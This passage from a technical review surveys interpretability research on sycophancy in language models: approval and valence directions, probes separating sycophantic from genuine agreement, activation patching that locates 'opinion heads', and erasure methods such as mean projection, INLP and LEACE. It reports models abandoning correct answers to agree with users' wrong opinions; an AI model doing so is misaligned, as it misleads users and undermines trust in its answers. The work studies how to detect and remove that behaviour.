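In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used reversed questions for an axis they built from a user's approval. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs and the user replies +1 or −1 according to a rule the model does not know, such as "include a dash". Once the model has found the rule, it satisfies it on the first attempt in the next paragraph. The researchers fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B and subtracted the average activation before the dash in that paragraph from the average after it. The resulting direction contrasts text written before and after the model has done what the user rewards.

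This direction tracked the model's confidence in its own work. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 455 competition mathematics problems, then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" Activations scored higher on the axis for "yes" answers than for "no" answers. When the question was whether the answer was incorrect, the order reversed, so the axis does not simply represent an affirmative reply. Steering toward high value made the model more likely to call its answer correct, less likely to call it incorrect, and less likely to stop and correct itself while working.

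Removing such a direction to remove approval could therefore change the model's confidence in its answers. However, the user in the game gave +1 only when the model had satisfied the rule, so we cannot distinguish approval from correctness in the data. Jiang and colleagues also studied only one model and did not compare the axis with a truth direction.

They did find that a preference learned in training can affect confidence on an unrelated task. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to make 50 copies of the model favour one word each, such as "grapefruit". The favoured word then scored highest of the available options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers told some of these models to use the favoured word in a program's variable names, the models behaved as if they were more confident, writing fewer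 comments and shorter code, just as they did when steered toward high value.

Steering a model's valence while it processes text can also influence its later choices. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a valence direction from passages describing good and bad psychological states. They had a model write about two meaningless "zones" without steering, then reprocess the same text with steering applied only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The model favoured the steered zone after positive steering and avoided it after negative steering, an effect that was robust in five of seven models. The text was identical in every condition, so the influence must have passed through information stored from the earlier tokens.

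In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before preference training and emerged mainly during DPO. This is consistent with preference training linking a model's choices to how favourably it represents the options (their valence). But the choice in this experiment had no correct answer, so the result does not show that valence changes factual judgements.

A single direction may also miss most of a model's information about valence. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used short emotional stories to derive a valence direction in 14 models. In one of them, Qwen3-4B, a probe distinguished positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.909. After the valence direction was projected out, a newly trained probe still reached 0.907. Removing random directions caused a smaller drop, so the valence direction did carry some sentiment information, but the model also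 represented nearly all of it elsewhere. Removing only the axis Lu and colleagues found might therefore leave valence just as readable.

### Two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied agreement with a user rather than evaluation of a claim. Their data covered arithmetic and simple facts about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They varied whether the user was right, whether the reply repeated the user's claim and whether it praised the user. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction between examples of that behaviour and all other examples, using activations at the end of the reply.

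In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, were nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (cosine about 0.07) and became somewhat more similar again after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

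Classification errors in Llama-3.3-70B help explain the change. In early layers, a classifier misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost never confused agreement with disagreement. In late layers, it misclassified only 7%. Early activations thus represent whether the reply repeats the user's claim, and later ones also distinguish repeating a true claim from repeating a false one.

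Perpendicular directions do not rule out a shared agreement axis, however. Measure all activations from their overall average, and suppose that the data contain equal numbers of genuine agreements, sycophantic agreements and the two corresponding kinds of disagreement. Let a be the average activation over both kinds of agreement, and let q be half the difference between them. Genuine agreements then average a + q and sycophantic ones a − q. The difference-in-means directions are multiples of these two vectors. If a and q are perpendicular, the cosine between the directions is

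cos = (|a|² − |q|²) / (|a|² + |q|²)

This value is 0.99 when the shared agreement vector a is 14 times as long as the correctness vector q, and zero when the two have the same length. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore occur with a unchanged, if q grew to a similar length. The partial realignment after layer 30 would follow if a became somewhat longer than q again.

Steering tests separability more directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement and found that, averaged over layers, the frequency of that behaviour changed by 16.6 percentage points, while no other behaviour changed by more than 1.0 point. Steering away from genuine agreement reduced it by 8.7 points and changed the others by at most 0.4 points on average.

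But a single agreement direction would explain these results more simply. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every correct claim and hardly any incorrect ones. A push toward agreement of any kind therefore had room to increase agreement only with incorrect claims, and a push toward disagreement had room to reduce agreement only with correct ones, so both would have looked selective. Steering remained selective after the researchers projected out the directions for the other behaviours, but the same limits applied.

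The evidence that praise is separate is stronger. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward praise changed agreement with incorrect claims by only 0.4 points on average, while changing praise by 9.3. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where agreement changed by 7.9 points and praise by 38.8.

A test on harder questions mostly avoids the problem with the limits. The researchers steered Qwen3-30B on a version of TruthfulQA in which users suggest answers. They did not check beforehand whether the model knew the correct answers, so some of its agreement with false claims may reflect ignorance. Without steering, 49.8% of its replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Steering away from sycophantic agreement reduced these to 45.3% and 6.0%. Steering toward genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and agreement with misinformation to 50.7%. Steering can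 therefore change the two behaviours somewhat independently, but the effects were small.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both sets of findings fit a model that has a general axis of assent and also represents, partly along other directions, whether the claim it assents to is true. Lu and colleagues could not have detected a difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement, because they did not vary whether a user's claim was correct. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not vary how good or bad a claim sounded, so they could not have detected an overlap between valence and assent. An edit would have to preserve the model's information about whether it is agreeing with something false, and neither study compared the direction that encodes this information with the truth direction for plain statements.

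Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made this comparison in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. To study sycophancy, they asked the model science and mathematics questions neutrally, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. In half the data, the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and in the other half, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the user in both halves, so a probe had to distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

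Probes trained on one type of statement worked well on the others but barely beat chance on sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophancy data did well on sycophancy but poorly on plain statements. The model evidently represents sycophantic and genuine agreement differently, but not mainly along the direction that separates true statements from false ones. An edit that protects only the truth direction for plain statements could therefore still damage the model's ability to distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

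A probe trained on all the data together performed well on every type of statement, so the types share a direction. But after projecting out the directions that worked across many types, the researchers could still find others that classified one type accurately and the rest at close to chance. There is therefore no single truth direction that an edit could protect.

Ying and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether a probe trained on one type of data would work on another. The ordinary cosine between probe directions explained 56% of the variation in performance, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations explained 98%. The weighted cosine has the same formula as the correlation of scores above, so correlated scores, such as those Lu and colleagues reported, indicate how well a probe for one property will detect another. The ordinary cosine indicates how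 much of one direction a projection along the other will remove. That matters more for the proposed edit, and the axes in Lu and colleagues' study are further apart by the ordinary cosine.

Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, appears to make the model's representation of sycophancy less similar to its representations of other forms of truth. In the raw versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on plain statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. In Qwen models, probe directions also became less similar, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The researchers suggest that this shift may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than raw models. It is uncertain whether assistants are more sycophantic, though, since Yang and colleagues found that raw models sometimes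 give in more often.

The direction that best predicts whether a statement is true may also not be the one the model uses to answer questions. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most truth directions specific to one type of data slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The most general truth direction slightly reduced that preference, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced it more. The effects were small and rarely changed an answer. Still, an edit that preserves the most general direction may preserve information that the model's answers do not depend on.

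### Truth directions that move with context

Truth and approval directions that are perpendicular in one set of prompts might not be perpendicular in another. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tested how added text affects truth vectors in *How Context Shapes Truth*, using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with or without an accompanying passage, and calculated the truth vector as the model's activation before the true response minus its activation before the false one. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never matched exactly.

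Passages that contradicted what the models knew turned the truth direction more than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, contradictory passages turned it 12 to 22 degrees further than random text did, while passages that agreed turned it at most 5 degrees further. A user who states a false belief also contradicts what the model knows, so the truth direction may move most when a model is at risk of sycophancy.

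However, these angles may reflect assent as much as truth. The study calculates each vector by subtracting the activation for refuting a statement from the activation for supporting it, and reverses the order if the statement is false. Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the study would have measured the same angles if the activations encoded only whether the model was about to support or refute the statement.

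A conversation can reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it processed "yes" or "no" answers to simple factual questions. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's readings, which suggested that the probe was tracking the answer expected in the conversation. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to identify the factual answer whichever answer the prompt called for.

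The new probe still failed in some longer conversations. After a scripted exchange in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy also fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model took each side.

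Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as the model playing a role, not as a change in its underlying knowledge. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. They tested only a few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed little. But in the larger model, a direction chosen to represent facts came to follow what the model had been asserting. The same steering could also have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. An approval direction estimated from single questions could therefore have a different effect after a user and a model have agreed for several turns.

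## Where a user's opinion enters the answer

An edit has to act on a particular part of the model, at a particular layer and token. In the helium example, information about the user's "(B)" has to reach the last token of the prompt before it can change the answer. Two methods help find where this happens: the logit lens, which reads an activation, and activation patching, which replaces one.

### Reading and replacing activations

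The logit lens shows which answer a model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Normally, the model converts only the activation after the last layer into a score for each possible next token, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activation hₗ after layer l:

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

Norm rescales the activation, the matrix W turns it into one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a four-choice question, researchers can compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If each is about 25%, no answer is visible at that layer.

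The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an output, but later layers can also use information in other forms. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as forming plurals, can work even where the lens cannot decode them.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now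 answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

### Patching the helium question

Chen and colleagues applied this method to three versions of each question. The plain version contained no opinion, and the opinion version added the user's wrong answer. The third version swapped the labels of the correct and wrong answers in the plain version, so that helium became B. The model answers B to the opinion version of the helium question because it follows the user, and to the third version because B is correct.

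For a single layer, the experiment works as follows:

1. Run the plain prompt, to which the model answers D, and save the last token's activation at that layer.
2. Run the opinion prompt, to which the model answers B.
3. Run the opinion prompt again, overwrite the last token's activation at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back from B to D.

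The measure uses Δ, the logit of D minus the logit of B:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect. Chen and colleagues repeated this at every layer, first with the opinion prompt and then with the label-swapped prompt.

The analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and incorrectly after a wrong opinion. For 32.8% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably knew, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer.

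The logit lens showed no answer in this model until layer 17. From that layer on, the correct answer became more probable in the plain run, and the user's answer became more probable in the opinion run. Patching the label-swapped prompt also had almost no effect before layer 17. But patching the opinion prompt began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, so the last token must have received information about the opinion several layers before it received an answer. Chen and colleagues call these two steps opinion registration and answer retrieval.

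When a patch between layers 12 and 16 restores the correct answer, the saved activation cannot have supplied it, because the model has not yet retrieved an answer at those layers. The later layers must retrieve the answer from the rest of the prompt, so the model's knowledge remains available even after the opinion has reached the last token.

### Why earlier work pointed to later layers

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described sycophancy as a late override of learned knowledge. They placed a wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions and found that seven models, mostly with around 7 billion parameters, agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. They then used the logit lens to read the four options' logits at each layer, and rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without an opinion diverged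 between layers 16 and 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The models' full output distributions diverged only in later layers, which they interpreted as a second, deeper stage.

They also patched Llama at the layer where they judged this divergence to be greatest. They give that layer as about 23 in one passage, but they patched layer 32, the last. Patching in activations from the plain run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But the last layer's activation determines the output almost directly, so replacing it would change the answer regardless of the layer at which the opinion had entered.

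Chen and colleagues' patching shows that the opinion already had an effect at layers where the logit lens showed nothing. It also suggests the opinion misdirects retrieval rather than overriding an answer the model has retrieved. Wang and colleagues' scores fit this interpretation, because the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion was present.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that the correct answer is erased. They gave models medical questions with hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers at which Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. Joswin and colleagues trained probes on prompts without a hint to identify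 the correct letter from the last token's activation, then applied the probes to prompts with a hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

This result shows that the last token no longer represents the correct letter, but the model may still represent the correct answer at other tokens, as one of the paper's examples suggests. When asked to reason about a diabetic patient's urine, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct values but then chose the hinted option, which contradicted them.

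### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues patched the output of each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads separately to find which ones bring the user's opinion to the last token.

From layer 17 onward, the heads that mattered most for the opinion prompt also mattered most for the label-swapped prompt (the effects correlated at 0.85). These retrieval heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give. Before layer 17, a few heads had a substantial effect only on the opinion prompt. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads because probes could recover the user's answer from their outputs much better than they could recover the correct answer.

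Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the researchers used free-form trivia questions, which have no answer letters. Eight of ten also recurred when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn, and when the user described it without naming it, for example describing hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". These heads therefore do more than copy a letter or word from the prompt.

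Opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues transferred head outputs between unrelated trivia questions and measured how much more likely the model became to give the wrong answer suggested in the question the outputs came from. Opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect of retrieval heads. Most of what they carry is apparently usable only within its own prompt, where later layers can match the reference to an answer.

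This could make the signal hard to capture with a single direction, because a reference to B differs from a reference to C. Joswin and colleagues found a similar problem at the layer where the hinted answer takes over. For each question, they subtracted the activation without the physician's hint from the activation with it. Adding this difference back to that question's unhinted activation switched 63 to 82% of answers to the hinted one, but adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7%, no more than a random vector did. This may be because shifts toward different letters, such as one from C to B and another from B to C, cancel out when averaged.

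Opinion heads also exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Chen and colleagues inserted a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)." into prompts for the raw and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads. The assistant's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the raw model, while the strongest retrieval heads barely differed (0.118 against 0.117). Later training appears to have amplified an existing mechanism. "Opinion" may be too narrow a name, because these heads also respond to a statement that nobody claims to believe and may carry any answer the prompt asserts.

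### Ablating heads

Patching is impractical as an edit because it requires a version of the prompt without the opinion, and anyone who has that version could use the model's answer to it. Ablation doesn't require a second prompt, but it sets a head's output to zero, which removes the opinion signal along with anything else the head contributes.

The table shows the effects of patching several opinion heads together and of ablating them one at a time. Because of how the researchers selected the questions, sycophancy and plain accuracy both start at 100%, and accuracy with a wrong opinion starts at zero.

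| Model | Retrieval begins | Sycophancy after patching | Largest gain in accuracy with a wrong opinion, one head ablated | Largest loss of plain accuracy, one head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | layer 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | layer 28 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

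Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of Llama's sycophancy with little loss of plain accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal is spread over more heads, so no single ablation achieves as much.

These tests included only questions that the model already answered correctly, so they could not show whether ablation also makes a model ignore good advice. This is worth checking because models became less likely to correct their own mistakes in Shapira and colleagues' experiment with zeroed weights.

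The choice of prompts used to find the heads can reverse the effect of ablation. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, which finds heads that respond to whether a claim is false. Ablating those that also responded to false statements outside a conversation raised sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% to 70%). In Gemma-2-27B, projecting out the average difference between the two kinds of prompt raised agreement with users' false claims from 10.5% to 100%. Chen and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without an opinion, so they found heads that carry the opinion rather than heads that help keep the model from agreeing with it.

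Ablation can also fail because other heads perform the same function. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes several sycophancy heads as backups for one another. Ablating six important heads together had only 17 to 24% of the sum of their separate effects. Pandey found that ablation was informative in models with up to about 7 billion parameters but not in those with 70 billion, where the relevant information is more widely distributed. Chen and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion parameters, so much larger models may not have similarly small sets of heads.

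### Pressure that takes another route

A user can also object without proposing an answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they help to suppress it. Patching some of these heads had the opposite effect when the user did name an answer, making the model favour that answer more. Ablating them to protect against "Are you sure?" might therefore increase agreement with stated opinions.

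Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, had already studied this kind of pressure at the level of attention heads. When they disabled about 4% of a model's heads, the rate at which it apologised after being challenged fell from 100% to 18%. But a model can apologise without changing its answer. Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions but switched from a correct to a wrong answer on 81.11%.

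*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often models changed their answers. Steering selected heads reduced the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. Adding random vectors to attention outputs also reduced it, to 42.7%. In Gemma-3-4B, steering reduced the rate only from 40.7% to 34.4%.

Persuasive text can also change an answer by redirecting the model's attention to a different option. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of misleading arguments, placed before the answer options, in four model families. In Llama-3, the main effect passed through an attention head in layer 17 that copies whichever option it attends to. Earlier heads responded to key words in the argument and changed the activations of the option tokens, which made the layer-17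 head attend to the wrong option. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

This agrees with Chen and colleagues' account that outside influence misdirects retrieval, but here the influence acts through the option tokens. Prompt order may explain the difference. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so an argument placed before the options can change their activations, while an opinion stated after them cannot. An edit that blocks opinion heads from writing to the last token could therefore still let an argument influence the answer through the option tokens.

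### Choosing where to edit

The most promising place to edit out a user's stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B is the last token between layers 12 and 16. An edit there can remove the opinion before it affects retrieval, and it leaves the retrieval heads intact. From layer 17 onward, the last token increasingly represents the user's answer, and removing that answer would not by itself supply the correct one.

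Editing the retrieval step can also work. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to where the copying heads attend. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points across the four models and preserved about 95% of the answers the models had given correctly without persuasion. But it changes the mechanism the model uses to answer every such question, so any error in the correction can also affect answers to prompts without persuasion.

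High probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Genadi and colleagues detected sycophancy from Gemma-3-4B's residual stream at layer 15 with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream barely changed how often the model abandoned its answers (41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering).

Even patching does not guarantee a good choice of where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an older open model, and then tried to overwrite them by editing weights at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, but where patching had located each fact explained only another 0.1%. The result may not carry over to blocking a user's opinion, which is a different task from overwriting a stored fact, but a location found by patching still needs testing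 with the edit itself. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a model's response to weak steering predicted the effects of stronger steering much better than locating the information did. A researcher could therefore use patching to select a few candidate heads or layers, then try a weak version of the edit at each.

An edit chosen in this way would cover only the kinds of pressure used to select it. Protecting against stated opinions, bare challenges and persuasive arguments would probably require editing several sets of heads, and editing at the option tokens as well as the last token. The experiments on sycophancy and persuasion concern influence from users and other sources, so they do not show where to remove the influence of the model's own evaluation of a claim.

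## Removing approval by linear projection

A linear edit that removes approval takes four steps:

1. Collect activations for claims labelled for both truth and approval.
2. Estimate how the activations vary with approval.
3. Choose an eraser, a function r(x) = Px + b that turns each activation x into one from which linear probes cannot predict approval. P is a matrix and b a fixed vector.
4. Insert the eraser into the model, so that later layers receive r(x) instead of x.

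Most published methods differ only in the third step. For truthfulness, the data and the estimate matter more, because they determine whether the eraser removes only approval or also removes some of the information about truth.

### Collecting activations

The data should include approved truths, disapproved truths, approved falsehoods and disapproved falsehoods. To study a user's approval, a researcher can present each claim twice, once with a user who believes it and once with a user who doubts it, so that truth and approval are not associated. The activations should come from the layer and token where the eraser will act. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues' patching experiments suggest the last token of the prompt, between layers 12 and 16.

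The model's own evaluation of a claim is harder to balance because the researcher cannot set it directly. The labels have to come from the claims themselves, for instance from ratings of how kind or respectable each claim sounds, and these ratings may well correlate with whether the claim is true.

### How truth gets into the approval direction

The usual estimate of the approval signal is δ, the difference between the mean representations of approved and disapproved claims. If approved claims are more often true, δ also contains part of the difference between true and false claims.

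A formula from He and colleagues separates the two parts. Let z be 1 for approved claims and 0 for disapproved ones. The covariance between x and z is a multiple of δ, and it equals

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of claims that are true. The vectors c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between activations and approval among false and true claims, respectively. Users approve of a share ρ₀ of false claims and a share ρ₁ of true claims. The average activations are m₀ for false claims and m₁ for true claims. The last term is the contribution of truth, which is zero if users approve of true and false claims equally often.

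In the earlier worked example, the activation has a truth coordinate t and an approval coordinate a, each with added noise, and truth and approval agree for 80% of claims. Both c₀ and c₁ are (0, 0.32), which lies entirely along the approval coordinate. The average activations for true and false claims differ by (2, 1.2), and ρ₁ − ρ₀ is 0.6, so the truth term is 0.25 × 0.6 × (2, 1.2) = (0.3, 0.18). Adding this to (0, 0.32) gives (0.3, 0.5), which points along (0.6, 1). With 60% agreement, the direction would be (0.2, 1), and with 50% it would be (0, 1), which is approval alone.

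A researcher with unbalanced data can still avoid the truth term by computing the difference in means separately for true and false claims. This requires enough examples of the rarer combinations, such as true claims that users reject.

The estimate also needs a comparison with chance, because two directions estimated from the same model can be similar for reasons unrelated to their labels. Pandey computed the cosine between a sycophancy direction and a lying direction in six models and compared it with a baseline from 500 random permutations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was 0.437, slightly above the baseline's 95th percentile of 0.38. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine was 0.728 and the 95th percentile was 0.49.

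A direction that separates two groups well may account for very little of the variance in the activations, or for most of it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. The direction for sycophancy captured 0.1% of the variance in a Gemma model and 84.7% in a Llama model. Principal component analysis would probably miss a direction that captures as little variance as the one in Gemma. Removing the direction would be a much larger intervention in the Llama model.

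Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and truth directions from earlier work. This suggests that projection could remove approval without removing much information about truth, but an approval direction estimated from unbalanced data could still overlap with a truth direction.

### Projecting out the difference in means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed the simplest eraser, mean projection. It removes the component of each activation along δ:

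r(x) = x − (δ·x / δ·δ)δ

Applying the same formula to δ gives zero, so approved and disapproved claims have the same average activation after one projection. In the example, δ has the direction (0.6, 1). For an approved truth at (1, 1), the fraction is 1.6/1.36, or about 1.18. Subtracting 1.18 × (0.6, 1) leaves about (0.294, −0.176).

Linear guardedness holds exactly when the averages are equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves this in two parts, given here for the case of approval.

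- Suppose the averages are equal. A linear probe then has the same average score in both groups. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss used to train most probes, replacing every score in a group by the group's average cannot increase the average loss. The result is a constant guess, so no linear probe does better than the best constant guess.
- Suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess, which gives every claim the probability p, the overall share of approved claims. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the probe's weights is then −p(1 − p)δ. Since this is not zero, a small step in the direction δ lowers the loss, and the probe does better than the constant guess.

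"Better" here means lower loss, not higher accuracy. Suppose half of the claims are approved and, after projection, 90% of the approved claims score 1, the other 10% score −9, and every disapproved claim scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of all claims correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify such outliers as the main weakness of mean projection. They also propose using a multidimensional median instead of the mean, but computing it takes too much computation for vectors with many dimensions.

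Mean projection suits a first experiment. It needs only two averages, and because it is an orthogonal projection, it never makes an activation longer.

### Iterative null-space projection

An older method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), uses the weights of trained probes instead of the difference in means. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove gender from word vectors. Applied to approval, it repeats the following loop:

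1. Train a linear probe to predict approval from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the null space of the probe's weights w, which is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. The probe can no longer distinguish any of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until no probe predicts approval better than guessing the more common label.

Each new set of weights is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so after k rounds the eraser is

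P = I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ − … − ŵₖŵₖᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and each ŵ has length one. In the original experiment, a linear classifier could initially distinguish male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

INLP needs several rounds because a probe's weights generally do not point along δ. After one round, the difference between the group averages is δ − (ŵ·δ)ŵ, which is zero only if ŵ and δ are parallel. In the worked example, a probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to (0.15, 0.89). After this direction is projected out, the approved claims average about (0.42, −0.07) and the disapproved claims about (−0.42, 0.07), so a second probe can still predict approval. The second round removes the only remaining dimension, and with it all the information about truth. Two rounds would do less damage in a real model, which has thousands of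 dimensions, but each round still removes a dimension that may carry other information.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender in word vectors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated their experiments and found that one mean projection was enough for linear guarding, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. INLP seemed better on some measures, such as how well the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. But adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements, so the improvements did not come from removing more gender information.

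*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) raises the same concern about using INLP to test whether a model relies on a property, and recommends mean projection or LEACE instead.

One refinement of INLP is more useful here. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that a dataset as a whole could be guarded for gender while gender remained predictable within one profession, such as nursing. They therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. The equivalent for approval is to train each probe only on true claims or only on false ones. In the worked example, either probe would use only the approval coordinate, and projecting it out would leave the truth coordinate unchanged.

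### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible change to the activations. An eraser r(x) = Px + b guarantees linear guardedness exactly when P Cov(x, z) = 0, meaning that P maps the approval direction to zero. Many matrices meet this condition, and LEACE chooses the one that minimises the average squared distance between r(x) and x:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

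Here μ is the overall average activation. The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Q projects onto the direction of W Cov(x, z), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the approval component in whitened coordinates, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

When approval has only two values, the formula simplifies to

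r(x) = x − δ · g·(x − μ) / g·δ, with g = Σ⁻¹δ

The vector g determines how much to subtract, and δ determines the direction. Mean projection uses δ for both. LEACE also subtracts along δ, but for g it uses the direction that linear discriminant analysis would find, which accounts for how the activations vary and how their coordinates are correlated.

*LEACE* illustrates how its method differs from orthogonal projection with an example that can be adapted to truth and approval. Suppose truth, t, and approval, a, are independent, each +1 or −1, and the activation is (t, t + a). Approval affects only the second coordinate, so orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which also removes its information about truth. LEACE uses the first coordinate to replace the second with t, so it removes only a. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for orthogonal projection.

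The same principle explains why LEACE is optimal. LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from combinations of coordinates that are uncorrelated with approval. This keeps each coordinate as close to its original value as linear guardedness allows, so LEACE is optimal no matter how we weight the coordinates when measuring the change.

In the worked example, the only such combination, up to scale, is s = t − 0.6a, calculated from the two noisy coordinates. The best predictions are 0.908s for the truth coordinate and −0.153s for the approval coordinate. At (1, 1), s is 0.4, so LEACE moves the activation to about (0.363, −0.061).

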